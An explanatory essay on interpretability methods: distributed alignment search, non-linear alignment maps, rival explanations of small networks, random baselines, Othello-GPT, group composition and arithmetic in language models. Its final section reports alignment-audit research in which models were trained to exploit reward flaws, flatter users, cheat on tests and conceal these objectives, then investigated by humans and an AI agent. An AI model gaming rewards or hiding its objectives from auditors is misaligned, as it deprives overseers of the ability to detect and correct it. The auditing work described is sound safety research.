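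Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which does not affect the network's behaviour, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways. In the toy network, patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, since the first and third neurons are normally equal. This divergence is harmless because the first neuron has no effect on the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which is pernicious because it changes the output through the dormant neuron.

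Distance from the nearest natural state would not reveal which patch is the problem, because the harmless state is 2.83 away and the pernicious one only 2.45. Tanyel and Ayvaz make a related point about DAS. Its edit along a single direction is never longer than the full difference between base and source, so it can activate an unusual pathway without making an unusually large change.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the full activation vector between layers, through which all earlier information about a token must pass, and confirming the result with other evidence about the circuit. This makes a direction less likely to rely on a disconnected part, but Tanyel and Ayvaz still found inflated effects, even at the last vector before the output.

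Potts, who also worked on the divergence research, says that research includes a version of DAS that keeps altered states closer to natural ones and still achieves the intended effects. This should rule out some of the stranger solutions. But in the toy network, preferring the closer state would lead to the wrong direction, so a researcher would still need to find out which route produced the effect.

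## Can different algorithms fit the same network?

Even if a researcher knows which route an intervention used, two different algorithms may pass the same tests. How easily this happens depends on which alignment maps are allowed. DAS looks for variables only in linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can take any reversible form, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it.

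### The theorem

DAS rotates the activation vectors of the base and the source, exchanges some of the resulting numbers, and rotates back. The theorem replaces the rotation with an arbitrary reversible function φ:

b′ = φ⁻¹(m · φ(s) + (1 − m) · φ(b))

- b, s and b′ are the base, source and edited vectors, as in the formula for DAS.
- φ rewrites a vector as an equally long list of new numbers, and φ⁻¹ turns such a list back into a vector.
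- m is 1 for the new numbers that stand for the variable and 0 for the others.

The theorem concerns any algorithm A and any network N that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
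5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions there is a φ for each layer such that

N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)

for every base and every source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100%, even if the researcher exchanges several variables at once.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost always meets the second condition, if we ignore numerical rounding. The theorem needs the fifth because an algorithm that always gives the right answer cannot describe a network that gives wrong ones.

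### A network with four states

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes XOR, meaning that it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when the answer is 1 and −1 when the answer is 0, and the second copies the first input. The rest of the network ignores the second neuron and outputs 1 if the first is positive and 0 otherwise.

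A researcher wrongly believes that this layer stores the first input and that later layers compare it with the second. To make the hypothesis pass, the researcher chooses a φ that gives each state a code of two equal numbers:

| Input | Activation vector | Code under φ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (−1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 |

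The first number in the code stands for the supposed variable. Codes 1 and 2 mean the first input is 0, and codes 3 and 4 mean it is 1. The second number carries everything else.

Now let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 0). Exchanging the first number gives the code (3, 1), which no input produces, so the researcher can choose which activation vector it represents. The hypothesis predicts an output of 1, because the first input becomes 1 and the second stays 0. Any unused vector with a positive first neuron works, such as (2, 0). There are 12 mixed codes of this kind and unlimited unused vectors for each output, so the researcher can make every swap succeed.

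A second researcher believes the layer stores the second input, so codes 1 and 3 stand for 0, and codes 2 and 4 stand for 1. For the same base and source, this hypothesis predicts an output of 0, because the second input is 0 in both. The second researcher assigns the code (3, 1) to (−2, 0) instead, and the network outputs 0. Both hypotheses reach an IIA of 100%, even though the later layers don't compare anything.

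A linear map cannot do this. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the first hypothesis predicts an output of 0. But the two activation vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), differ only in the second neuron. Exchanging them along any single direction changes the first neuron by at most 0.5, so it stays positive and the output stays at 1. Exchanging the whole vector also gives an output of 1.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The map has to give the right result for every possible swap, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The map succeeds by putting the network into states that no input produces, as the misleading direction did in the previous section's toy network.

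### Random networks with perfect scores

The theorem only shows that such maps exist, and training might never find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore used a reversible neural network as φ and trained it the same way as DAS. They first repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment from the original DAS study, in which a small network takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

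With linear maps, IIA for the equality relations was high in the early layers and fell substantially in the third, as in the original study. With the non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using a linear map would conclude that the relations are easiest to locate in the early layers, while one using the non-linear map would see no difference between layers.

In the best of five runs, the non-linear map also reached an IIA of more than 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. But the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% even in the trained network. A suitable map may exist even when training fails to find it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their φ was too small, because other experiments suggested that the network's state contained this information.

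Their second experiment used the sentences about Mary and John, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learn to complete these sentences, but less accurately than with the untrained versions.

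The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. The four-state example suggests why they can still score so well. Swapping part of the code between two different input sentences usually gives a mixed code, and the map can assign that mixed code to a state with the right output even if the network gets both sentences wrong.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to get the sentences right around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and were close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

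This pattern is better evidence than any of the perfect scores. If simpler and simpler maps can recover a variable as the network learns the task, training has probably made that variable easier for the network itself to use. Sutter and colleagues find this intuition appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

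### The non-linear representation dilemma

Restricting φ to linear functions removes the theorem's trivial solutions, but it also assumes that networks store their variables linearly. DAS will miss any variable stored in another way. More complex maps could find such variables, but success would then be less informative, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

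The dilemma matters in practice only if some variables are non-linear. The circles that a small network uses for modular addition are a weak example, because a circle lies in a plane and DAS can swap a whole plane. Sutter and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a 2024 study that found fundamentally non-linear representations in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Potts and Geiger, two of the developers of DAS, worked on that study.

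Researchers had much the same argument about flexible probes a few years earlier. Some tested whether the probe could also learn arbitrary labels, and others measured how accuracy rose with the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the field never settled the question. Interventions were supposed to avoid this problem, but it returns when the alignment map is flexible.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

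A strict map does not guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, using groups of ordinary neurons and no learned map. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then looked for every explanation that met the field's usual criteria:

| Search | Criterion | Result in one network |
|---|---|---|
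| Circuits | The circuit alone gives the right answer on all validation inputs | 85 circuits |
| Interpretations of a circuit | Each neuron can be labelled with a logic gate that is consistent with the gates before it | 536 per circuit on average |
| Algorithms | Every intermediate variable has an IIA of 100% | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Places for an algorithm | The same | 159 in total |

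Altogether they found more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and level of simplification but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

Part of this number comes from how they describe the variables. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. A certain neuron computes "not both inputs are 1" in half of them and "neither input is 1" in the other half, depending on whether the researcher divides its range of values at about 0 or at 0.32. Both labels are possible only because the neuron takes different values when none, one or two of the inputs are 1. A logic gate has two values, so any label must merge two of these three cases. A variable that counted the ones would fit the neuron without the researcher having to choose which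 cases to merge.

Some of the rival algorithms also differ less than they seem to. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had a perfect alignment with this second network. One computes "at least one, and not both" and another computes "not (both or neither)". These two are the same computation, because they use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two formulas repeat a check that cannot change the answer on ordinary inputs.

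Other differences are real. In the same network, either of two neurons can represent "at least one input is 1", so reporting only one of them as the variable's location is an arbitrary choice. Similarly, there are many working circuits because a network often has several sets of parts that could each perform the task alone.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fit rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that left out a good part of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place where an algorithm fit.

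Stricter conditions helped only a little. Training the networks to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places in the network where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

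Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations more effectively. The number fell as tasks were added, up to four tasks, presumably because the network had fewer spare components. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks with the same components. But nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, and there is little evidence from larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Each could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers to form a complete circuit.

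Starting from a hypothesised algorithm produced far fewer explanations than starting from a circuit. In a standard comparison, the average network had 107,000 circuit interpretations but only about ten perfect placements of algorithms, and these covered fewer than three different algorithms. One reason is that a placement has to pass intervention tests, whereas a circuit interpretation only has to match the states that ordinary inputs produce. Part of the difference also arises because the search for algorithms was limited to a list of 56 formulas.

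### Does the explanation work on new cases?

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before interpretability researchers did. If a program is just a series of states, then almost any object with enough states, such as a rock, could be said to run any program under a contrived enough translation. These "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that a good account of computation must restrict which translations are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account on causal abstraction and argues that such questions are best explored through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a translation is valuable if it also works in cases that were not used to construct it.

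Potts considers this the best protection against spurious results. He says that his group has compared DAS with random baselines since its earliest work, and that the structure DAS finds in random networks does not generalise meaningfully.

These baselines randomise different things, so they test different things. The Alpaca study compared trained directions with random directions in the same trained model, which shows that the choice of direction matters but not that the model's training does. CausalGym compares each method's score with its score on arbitrary labels, which measures how much the method can learn by itself. Only a network with random weights shows how a method would score if the network had learned nothing. According to Sutter and colleagues, causal methods, including DAS, sometimes score above chance on such networks too. Their results on trained networks still have value,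 but a researcher should compare them with the random network's score rather than with chance.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. The map that had seemed to find an algorithm in the language model had apparently learned facts about particular names. This supports the reply, because the spurious result failed a demanding test.

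However, the IIA of more than 80% in the random hierarchical-equality network came from held-out data. The objects in this task are lists of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the test pairs would hardly ever repeat an object from training. The map therefore generalised to new inputs of the same kind, even though the network was untrained. Sutter and colleagues do not know why their maps generalise this well. An ordinary held-out test is evidently not enough to rule out a spurious map, so a researcher should change something it is likely to depend on, such as the names.

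Potts also concedes that if a researcher trains the map on all relevant cases and it works perfectly, this is the strongest possible evidence for the causal claim, but no new case is left to separate real from spurious structure. The XOR networks are in this situation. Their four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, and the perfect placements pass on all of them. Researchers cannot use generalisation to choose between these rival placements unless they extend the task.

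He also concedes that a hard generalisation test does not overcome the theorem about non-linear maps. This is correct in that some map will always pass, because the theorem covers every input, including those in the test set. But the theorem does not guarantee that a researcher can find such a map by training on a limited number of examples, and the failure on new names shows that training sometimes does not find one. A test on new cases is therefore still useful evidence, as long as the researcher does not keep trying different maps until one passes.

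### Dead salmon and random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the results with methods that were standard at the time. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. If somebody tests 200 unrelated measurements at a 5% significance threshold, about ten will pass by chance.

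*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example from a language model. It runs a version of BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and averages each sentence's activation vectors over its tokens. Several principal components of these averages correlate with whether the review is positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe trained on the vectors also predicts this better than chance.

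These two results are misleading for different reasons. Each correlation is weak, and a standard correction for multiple tests would probably leave none of them significant. The probe's success may be real, because a random network still passes on a lot of information about the words in the text, as the work on SAEs in random networks also found. But this success doesn't show that the network computes a review's sentiment.

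The paper proposes to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(q(N), e(q))

where q is a question, such as what the network would output after a particular swap, q(N) is the true answer, e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference. IIA is a special case. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, then IIA = 1 − L(e).

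The next step is to run the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. For B random networks, one can calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the test can take little compute. Instead of randomising every weight, a researcher can randomise a single block, rotate the activation vectors at random, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each option tests a different alternative explanation. Randomising one block, for example, can show whether a result depends on what that block has learned.

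On the sentences about Mary and John, this test would reject the trained model's IIA of 100%, because untrained models also score 100% and p would be close to 1. The linear map would do much better, because its score rose as the model learned the task. Using only maps that fail on random networks may therefore partly resolve the dilemma. But if a variable is stored in such a complicated way that any map able to find it also succeeds on random networks, the test could neither confirm the variable nor rule it out.

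Comparison with a random baseline also cannot determine which explanation of a trained network is right. In the XOR networks, many incompatible explanations describe a network that solves the task, and they could all pass a comparison with a random network that does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and calls the comparison a low bar. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, along with the uncertainty from different samples and training runs. For causal methods, the main way to shrink this set is to ask more questions, particularly through interventions designed to distinguish the remaining explanations. If some of the explanations are exactly right, asking fewer questions cannot shrink the set, because an explanation that answers every question correctly also answers any subset correctly.

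Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, as long as they state the choice openly. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This exemption is reasonable, but it means that the test matters most when a researcher stops exploring and begins to make claims about the network.

### Are several valid explanations a defect?

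Two explanations can both be right if they describe the network at different levels of detail, as the two successful causal models of hierarchical equality do. The count of ones in the XOR network is related to the two logic gates in the same way, because the count determines whether both inputs are 1 and whether neither is.

Méloux and colleagues exclude this harmless kind of variety by comparing explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, but they leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary. They mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that reliably allows it.

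This pragmatic answer is convincing only for the kinds of prediction and control that somebody has tested. Explanations that fit the available data equally well can differ on new inputs, and the choice between them may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random starting point of training. A unique answer matters even more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that believing in a single true algorithm does not help unless the evidence can identify it.

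The four-state network shows why a high IIA often fails to do this. The two researchers predicted opposite outputs for the same base and source, and both predictions were correct because the researchers used different maps, so their swaps put the network into different states. If they had agreed beforehand to use the first researcher's map, the network would have output 1 and the second hypothesis would have failed. Searching separately for the best map for each hypothesis removes this direct conflict. Researchers can restore it by fixing the map before the comparison, or by finding an intervention that both sides accept and for which they predict different outputs.

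## What happened when the first hypothesis was wrong or missing?

A hypothesis can be nearly right and still lead to a wrong conclusion about a network. In 2022, researchers concluded that a network trained on the board game Othello stored the board in a non-linear form. A year later, others found a linear form in the same network by training their probes on different labels.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, and nothing about the board or the rules.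 After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that opened on C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

Li and colleagues hypothesised that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activation vectors. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained network, non-linear probes got at least 25% wrong, so their flexibility alone did not explain their success. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

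They also had causal evidence. They adjusted the activation vectors until the non-linear probe classified one square as holding a disc of the other colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted legal moves the network missed and illegal moves it included as errors. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.72 for the unedited network.

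Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc by its owner. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy of their probes at the best layer:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
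| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The relation between the two sets of labels explains these results. Let the turn be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let the owner be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

colour = owner × turn

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores the owner and the turn along separate directions, a linear probe cannot recover the colour, because it can add the two numbers but not multiply them. A non-linear probe can learn the multiplication.

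The score of 75% is about what a linear probe would get if it learned nothing about colour. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would also get half of the remaining 47% right, for a total of about 76%.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation vectors. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. But the new result is better evidence that the network stores ownership rather than colour. The "mine" direction has to make a disc black when Black is about to move and white when White is, so a fixed direction could hardly work if the network stored colours. The earlier method used a non-linear probe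 to calculate a separate change for each position, so it could have worked whether the network stored ownership or colour.

The claim that the network represents the board therefore survived, but not the claim that the representation is non-linear. *Emergent World Representations* had good controls and causal tests, but these could not reveal that a slightly different variable would have a simpler representation. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also doubt that there is always a right answer about which variable is the natural one. If a network calculated gravity and one of its neurons held the squared distance between two objects, a researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law.

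Researchers could have inferred the better labels from the rules of Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. It reports similar accuracies and finds that linear probes work even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained larger models from several families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also supports the claim that they learn the board.

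The corrected hypothesis is also incomplete. If the network used the board to work out the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the opposite. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, such as one based only on the discs around an empty square. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, so the network may use both the board and the simpler rules. Testing the board variable alone would not have revealed the simpler rules.

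### What sparse autoencoders found in Othello-GPT

SAEs also produced features for "mine" and "yours", but only after Nanda and colleagues had published their result. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists features for an opponent's disc on f-1, the player's own disc on e-2, an empty square at c-3 and a legal move at b-3. It reports finding every type of feature known from earlier work on the network.

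Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar chess network. They too found that interpretable features usually depended on whose turn it was, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned".

It is unclear whether SAEs would have corrected the mistake in 2022. A feature for "my disc on e-2" is active for black discs on half of the turns and for white discs on the other half. Someone who expected features for black and white might have dismissed it as a mixture of the two. This expectation affects how people interpret the SAE's features, even though it doesn't affect the SAE's training.

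Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs with two measures that use the true board. Coverage finds the feature that best matches each fact about the board, such as a black disc on e-2, and averages the quality of these matches. Reconstruction uses only features that are reliable when active, meaning that a particular fact holds at least 95% of the time, and measures how well they jointly predict the board. Both measures have a maximum of 1. These are the best results for Othello:

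| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAE could reconstruct the board well even though few of its features matched a single square. A feature for a common arrangement of discs would, when active, reliably indicate each disc in the arrangement, but it would be inactive in most positions where any one of those discs is present. Several such features together could therefore recover a square that none of them represents alone.

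The untrained network scored far lower than the trained one, whereas Heap and colleagues found that features from trained and untrained language models often received similar interpretability scores. Scoring features against the board distinguishes the two networks because a feature scores well only if it matches facts that the network would have to compute from the moves. Supervised scoring therefore made the evaluation of an unsupervised method more informative.

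But these measures would not have shown which labels were right, because Karvonen and colleagues used only activation vectors from just before White's moves, where "mine" always means white. They also acknowledge that the list of facts reflects what researchers considered important.

### Two accounts of group composition

Some disagreements concern the algorithm rather than the labels. Five items in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations, and doing one permutation after another always gives a permutation. Mathematicians call a collection with such a rule a group, and combining two members is called group composition. Addition modulo 100 is another example.

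Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations. They began with a hypothesis from earlier work on modular addition, where a network represents each number as a rotation. A rotation can be written as a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles. Every finite group has a set of matrices that combine the same way its members do, called a representation of the group.

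The hypothesised algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, ρ(c)⁻¹ undoes the other two matrices, and the trace takes its highest possible value. For rotations, the score is twice the cosine of the difference in angle, as in the network that adds by moving around circles.

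Permutations of five items have several representations, and two of them accounted for most of the main network's behavior. One records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. Scores calculated from these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's own scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only this part of the scores, the network's loss on test pairs fell by 70%. The weights that encode the inputs also contained little except the entries of these matrices.

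Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this experimental setup and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". They started by looking at the inputs to individual hidden neurons. One histogram showed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, and the same was true of almost every other neuron.

Their explanation is easiest to follow for a single question, namely whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the item from place 5 to some place i. The second takes the item in some place j and moves it to place 1. The answer is yes if i and j are the same. In their example, a neuron receives 2i − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2j from the second, which add up to

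(2i − 6) + (6 − 2j) = 2(i − j)

The neuron outputs this number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If i is 4 and j is 2, the output is 4, so the answer is no. An output of 0 is ambiguous, because i could be equal to j or smaller than j. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when i is smaller, so if both neurons output 0, the answer is yes.

The permutations that send a given starting place to a given destination form a set called a coset, which gives the coset circuit its name. There are 25 pairs of starting place and destination, and knowing whether a permutation belongs to the coset for each pair is enough to identify it. Stander and colleagues found that the network's output weights use this information in almost exactly this way.

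### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts in this dispute overlap more than they seem to. One can write a permutation of five items as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation moves the item in place j to place i, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Apart from a constant part, the matrices contain the same information as the standard representation.

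If the tables replace ρ in the formula, the trace is the number of items that c moves to the same place as the true answer does. The right answer scores 5, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 3. An ideal set of coset neurons gives the same scores, because each pair of neurons determines one entry of the table for the combined permutation, and the entries that match c add up to the same number.

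The encoding of the inputs also fits both accounts, because a number such as 2i − 6 is a weighted sum of the entries in one column of the table. Much of the evidence for the representation account therefore supports the coset account too. This reasoning covers only cosets defined by a place and a destination, but Stander and colleagues also found neurons for other kinds of cosets, which correspond to other representations.

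The accounts still differ about the hidden neurons. Matrix multiplication in general would allow a neuron to mix many entries and take many values, whereas the coset account predicts only a few values. Stander and colleagues tested this by comparing how much a neuron's input varied within each coset with how much it varied overall, and almost every neuron behaved as predicted. The coset account therefore describes more specifically how the hidden layer works, while the representation account correctly describes much of what goes in and comes out.

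A later theoretical paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), as its title indicates, derives the representations mathematically from the training process instead of inferring them from a trained network. It analyses networks that see every possible pair during training, whereas Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues kept some pairs for testing. Such a proof strengthens the case for describing the networks in terms of representations. It need not count against the coset explanation, because the numbers in the coset circuit are built from the entries of a representation.

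Chughtai and colleagues found the right mathematical setting by extending a hypothesis from a related task. They tested it by removing parts of the network, but this showed more clearly which information mattered than how the neurons combined it. Stander and colleagues noticed the missing detail by inspecting neurons without knowing what pattern to expect. They still needed group theory to recognise the pattern, and they then tested the circuit with interventions.

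### Addition with and without a carry

The schoolbook hypothesis about addition has not had a comparable success in large language models. In the test by Mueller and colleagues, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the IIA for this variable as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
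|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Neurons with a mask | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| PCA with a mask | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| SAE with a mask | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole-state patching | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

Even the 65% for Llama is less impressive given the choice of input pairs, because an intervention with no effect would score about 25%. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer should not change. In the non-random pairs, the answer should always change.

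Copying the finished answer could score even higher. For the pairs in which the answer should always change, Mueller and colleagues give the example of base 17 + 75 and source 11 + 71. The base's answer is 92, and removing its carry gives 82. That is also the source's answer, so a site that held only the finished answer would pass. If the other pairs of this kind are similar, such a site could score about 50% without any carry variable. Potts warned about this weakness of closely matched pairs.

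Mueller and colleagues think the difference between the models probably arises because Llama-3.1 represents a number such as 47 as a single token, while Gemma-2 splits it into digits. Scores may be low in both models because they have no carry variable, or because they store it non-linearly, in a form that DAS would miss.

Other researchers have proposed mechanisms that don't need a carry. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models combine many rough rules, which it calls a "bag of heuristics". Suppose one neuron raises the probability of answers between 40 and 49 and another raises the probability of answers that end in 2. Neither computes the sum, but together they make 42 the most likely answer to 17 + 25. The paper classifies individual neurons by rules like these. For example, one neuron in layer 30 promotes number tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". The paper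 describes it by a pattern in the result and the range in which the result falls.

On this account, many neurons would each contribute part of the tens digit, so a researcher could not change the carry from 1 to 0 in any single place. Exchanging a few of the neurons should have a small or irregular effect, which would fit the low scores. The low scores would also fit a carry that the models store non-linearly.

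*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) returns to the idea of rotation. It proposes that GPT-J, an older open language model, represents each number as a point on a helix. Going around a helix gives the position on a circle, as on a clock face, and going along it gives the rough size of the number. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents the two numbers as helices at their own tokens.
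2. It moves this information to the last token.
3. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 read the answer from that helix.

The paper found that a helix for the sum with only nine adjustable numbers described the activation vectors at some layers better than 27 principal components did. It also reports that this helix has a strong causal effect on the answer. Two other language models also had a helix for the sum, and the paper presents this as compelling evidence that all three use the same "Clock" algorithm.

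The evidence for the helix doesn't establish that conclusion. A helix for the sum shows how a model stores the answer, but not how the model computed it. A model could work out 42 from a collection of rough rules, or even with a carry, and then store it on a helix. The strongest evidence for the algorithm would have to come from the layers that combine the two numbers.

The helix and the heuristics may also describe some of the same neurons. The last digit of a number is its position on a circle with ten steps, and its rough size is its position along the helix. A neuron that responds to position on the circle could therefore look like a heuristic for answers that end in 5, and one that responds to position along the helix could look like a heuristic for a range of answers. The disagreement would then be about the previous step, where the model produces the sum.

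Both the carry and the Clock began as hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues took the carry from schoolbook arithmetic, and the Clock came from the small network trained on modular addition. Searching for heuristics does not require assuming one overall algorithm, but a researcher still has to decide which patterns count as a rule. A neuron that fits none of the chosen patterns would look meaningless even if it contributed to the calculation in a regular way.

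These studies do not all examine the same models, and Dalton's experiments used another, Olmo-3. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 tokenize numbers differently, so there is no strong reason to expect every model to use the same mechanism. Researchers can use a result from GPT-J to decide what to look for in Gemma-2, but they would still need to test Gemma-2 itself.

### Auditing a model without a hypothesis

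In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour and may not know what kind to expect. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

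This shows that people can sometimes find a hidden objective without starting from the right hypothesis. But four teams are too few for a reliable comparison of tools, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts each investigation afresh.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests. Some models learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which produced 56 models.

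The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

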